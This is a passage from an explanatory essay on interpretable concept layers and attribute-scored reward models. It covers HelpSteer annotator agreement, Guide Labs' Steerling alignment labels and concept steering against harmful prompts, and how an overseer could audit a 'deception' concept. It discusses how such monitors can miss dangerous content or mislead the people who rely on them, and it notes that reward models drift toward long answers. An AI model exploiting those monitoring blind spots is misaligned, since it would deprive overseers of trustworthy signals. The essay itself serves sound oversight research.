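| Moved once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1 | 48 | 83 |
| Other adjustments | 45 | 160 |
| Changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

Furby and colleagues count the single, decisive adjustments as attempts to correct an error. In most of the others, people seem to have been trying different values to learn what the model would do. This is a sensible use of a concept layer, and the researchers found that people needed several such interactions to understand the model. But it differs from the standard simulation, in which every intervention replaces a wrong value with the right one.

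The studies are too small to rule out a useful benefit. The doctors made only 120 judgements in total, so their accuracy is uncertain by at least eight points in either direction. The model was also right about only seven of the ten lesions, so a doctor who trusted it more would have gained little.

An earlier experiment that Furby and colleagues describe had a better result. Users of a document recommender could edit the concepts it had inferred about their interests, and its recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. These users had the authority to say what the concepts should be, because they knew best what they wanted to read. A dermatologist correcting "plaque" has no such authority over the annotator, and the answer predictor learned to use the word as the annotator applied it.

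### Scores for helpfulness and verbosity

Developers also use named, human-rated attributes to train chatbots. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. Many reward models give each answer a single score, but some score several attributes separately, which should let an overseer see why an answer scored well.

*HelpSteer* (2023) provided labels for this purpose. About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Only one annotator rated each answer, so nobody can calculate from the ratings how well people agreed. Researchers still use these labels. *ORBIT* (2026), for example, uses them to test a method for steering a language model towards more helpful, more coherent and less verbose answers.

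For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three of about 1,000 annotators rate each answer, and published the agreement between them. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Attribute | Initial ratings | After improvements | After dropping disputed answers |
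|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Some of the improvement is real, because the researchers clarified the guidelines on edge cases, such as whether an answer has to be coherent with earlier turns of the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear. But they also discarded ratings for differing from others. When three annotators differed widely on helpfulness, two more rated the answer, and the researchers kept only the three ratings closest to each other. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest and, at the end, answers whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. The final dataset leaves out about half of the ratings they collected.

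Selecting ratings this way raises kappa even if nobody's judgement improves. If five annotators rate an answer yes or no by tossing coins, at least three will match, so keeping the three closest ratings always gives perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 is much weaker, because the scale has five points and, judging by the average of 3.41 annotators per answer, only about a fifth of the answers had five annotators. But the 0.79 for helpfulness measures agreement only among the ratings the researchers kept, on the answers they kept. They may have dropped the kind of contentious question that some users ask a chatbot.

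Agreement on coherence was low partly because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average of 3.6 out of 4, and kappa falls when ratings vary little. This does not explain the disagreement on verbosity, where the ratings were well spread. To rate verbosity, annotators have to compare an answer's length with the length the question needed, and a kappa of 0.55 suggests that they often judged the needed length differently.

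Correctness ratings correlate 0.943 with helpfulness ratings, up from 0.853 in the first dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when nearly every answer is coherent, whether an answer is helpful depends largely on whether it is factually right. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation. If each published score is an average of three ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives both attributes a reliability of about 0.92. If their errors were independent, the two scores could not correlate above about 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. The higher observed correlation means that the errors are shared, as they would be if annotators who liked an answer also assumed it was correct. An overseer who sees high scores for both should therefore not treat them as independent evidence that the answer is good.

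The attribute scores have advantages over a single score. Reward models often come to prefer long answers, because longer answers tend to be more helpful in the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that a model with a separate verbosity score can learn to tell length from quality. The labels support this, since verbosity correlates only 0.06 with helpfulness. Their larger reward model also had the top score on a standard test of reward models in June 2024, at 92.0%. But that test checks whether the better of two answers gets the higher reward, not whether the "correctness" score measures correctness.

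### Eight labels for alignment

Guide Labs' language model Steerling has eight alignment labels, which relate more directly to safety and came from a fixed list instead of from clusters of tags. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a language model chose which of the eight were relevant to each passage.

In its account of this process, the company does not name or define the eight labels or report a separate check of their accuracy. Its general checks provide little evidence about these labels because they are only 8 of 33,732. If all eight were worthless, the average rating over the library would hardly change. A simple random sample of 100 labels would include one of the eight only about one time in forty.

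The annotator model's overall ratings are also lower in the more recent evaluation. Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) reported in *Atlas* that ratings of its labels clustered between 3.5 and 4.3 out of 5 on passages used to train it. In the 2026 report, the average was 2.94 on passages it was not trained on. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but performance on new text matters more for a model that labelled 11 billion passages.

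Guide Labs wants people to rely on concepts for safety. Its model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), promises to replace thousands of safety training examples with explicit control of concepts. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a first test on prompts that ask for harmful content, such as help with weapons or self-harm. Without intervention, 80% of the prompts produced harmful answers. Concept control lowered this to 29%, which was better than training a comparable model on 10,000 corrective examples.

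That is a large effect for a method that needs no retraining, although 29% of the prompts still worked. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because the test combined two techniques. One finds and suppresses the concepts that are active during a harmful answer. The other records the activity of all the concepts during the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes the same pattern on the model when it receives a harmful prompt. Because the second technique copies the whole pattern, it would work equally well if the concepts' names were shuffled. Guide Labs acknowledges that the approach depends on the quality of the concepts, but the 29% figure does not measure that quality.

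The link from concept to decision needs care too. Steerling computes the score of each possible next word as a sum of three parts: one from the named concepts, one from about 100,000 unnamed concepts, and a remainder. The sum is exact, which is a real advantage over explanations that someone reconstructs afterwards. To show how much of a prediction goes through concepts, Guide Labs uses

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

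In a hypothetical case where the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed concepts 8 and the remainder 1, this measure is 90%, but an overseer can read only 10% of what produced the word. She should therefore ask for the share contributed by the named concepts alone.

### Is a flawed concept better than none?

Defenders of concept layers can accept all of this and still argue that the alternative is worse, because an ordinary network gives an overseer nothing to read. Researchers can try to find concepts inside it after training, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that such methods may find information the model never uses. When a concept layer has a bad unit, somebody can notice it, find the cause and fix the labels.

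The reply is strong for errors that are frequent and visible in the photographs. If 43% of the faces a unit labels bald are not bald, an overseer who looks at ten of them has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one mistake. She needs only the photographs and a few minutes, without statistics or access to the training data.

Inspection is much worse at finding the cases a unit has missed. CelebA's labels miss about a quarter of bald people, but they make up only 0.4% of the faces labelled "not bald", so an overseer would have to look at about 730 of those faces to have a 95% chance of finding a bald person. For safety, missed cases are usually the more serious error. When a concept for dangerous content stays at zero, the overseer has no reason to look.

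She also needs to be able to judge the case herself. She can see whether a man has hair, but she cannot tell from a photograph whether "high cheekbones" refers to bone or to a smile, and she may not know whether a medical claim deserves a 4 for correctness. When she cannot judge, she is likely to trust the name. She would at least ask what "unit 17" responds to, while "correctness: 3.8" seems to need no explanation. The increased agreement in Furby and colleagues' studies suggests that this worry is justified, although the studies did not compare accurate names with misleading ones.

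On balance, a flawed concept layer is better than an opaque model for someone who treats its values as leads to follow up. It can be worse for someone who reads the concepts when she would otherwise have checked the case herself. How people use the layer depends partly on what developers tell them about each concept.

### What to ask for before relying on a concept

If a developer offers an overseer a concept called "deception" for monitoring a chatbot, she should first ask for the definition that the annotators used. It should settle edge cases, such as whether the concept covers a novel in which a character lies, a news report about a fraud, or a false statement that the speaker believes. Without a written definition, the developer cannot say what the concept's error rate measures.

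Annotators should have been able to answer "cannot tell". When Wu and colleagues relabelled CelebA faces by whether the mouth was open, they needed this option for 797 faces, including some where a microphone hid the mouth. The option may matter more for text, because a 150-token passage often ends before a reader can know whether a statement was a lie. Without it, annotators have to guess, and their guesses can't be distinguished from other labels.

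At least two people should label the same passages independently, and the developer should publish the counts before anyone discards the disagreements. If raw agreement is poor but final agreement is good, the overseer should ask what happened in between.

She also needs separate error rates for "present" and "absent" labels, each with an interval. If checkers find *p* as the share of wrong labels in a random sample of *n*, the usual 95% interval is

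*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 errors among 500 labels, this gives 20%, plus or minus 3.5 points. To halve the margin, the checkers would need 2,000 labels.

The formula fails when checkers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3/*n* instead. If checkers read 500 passages without the "deception" label and find no deception, up to 0.6% of such passages could contain it. In a collection of 11 billion, that would be about 66 million passages. For a rare concept, it is better to collect several hundred passages that people agree are deceptive and count how many have the label.

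Checks like these are practical for a few concepts. If two people each read 500 "present" and 500 "absent" passages for one concept, they make 2,000 judgements, which take about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Eight alignment labels would take 133 hours, and all 33,732 of Steerling's labels would take over 560,000 hours. Developers should therefore say which concepts they have checked, and overseers should not assume that the others are equally good.

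Finally, she should ask what happens when one attribute changes and the rest of the example stays the same. Skirzyński and colleagues count editing the input as a form of intervention, alongside correcting a concept value. For "deception", a tester could rewrite a dialogue so that the salesman tells the truth about the car, which should lower the concept value. The value should not change if the tester keeps the lie but replaces the car with a boat. The same method works for a reward model. Repeating each point of a correct answer in different words should raise its verbosity score without changing its correctness score.
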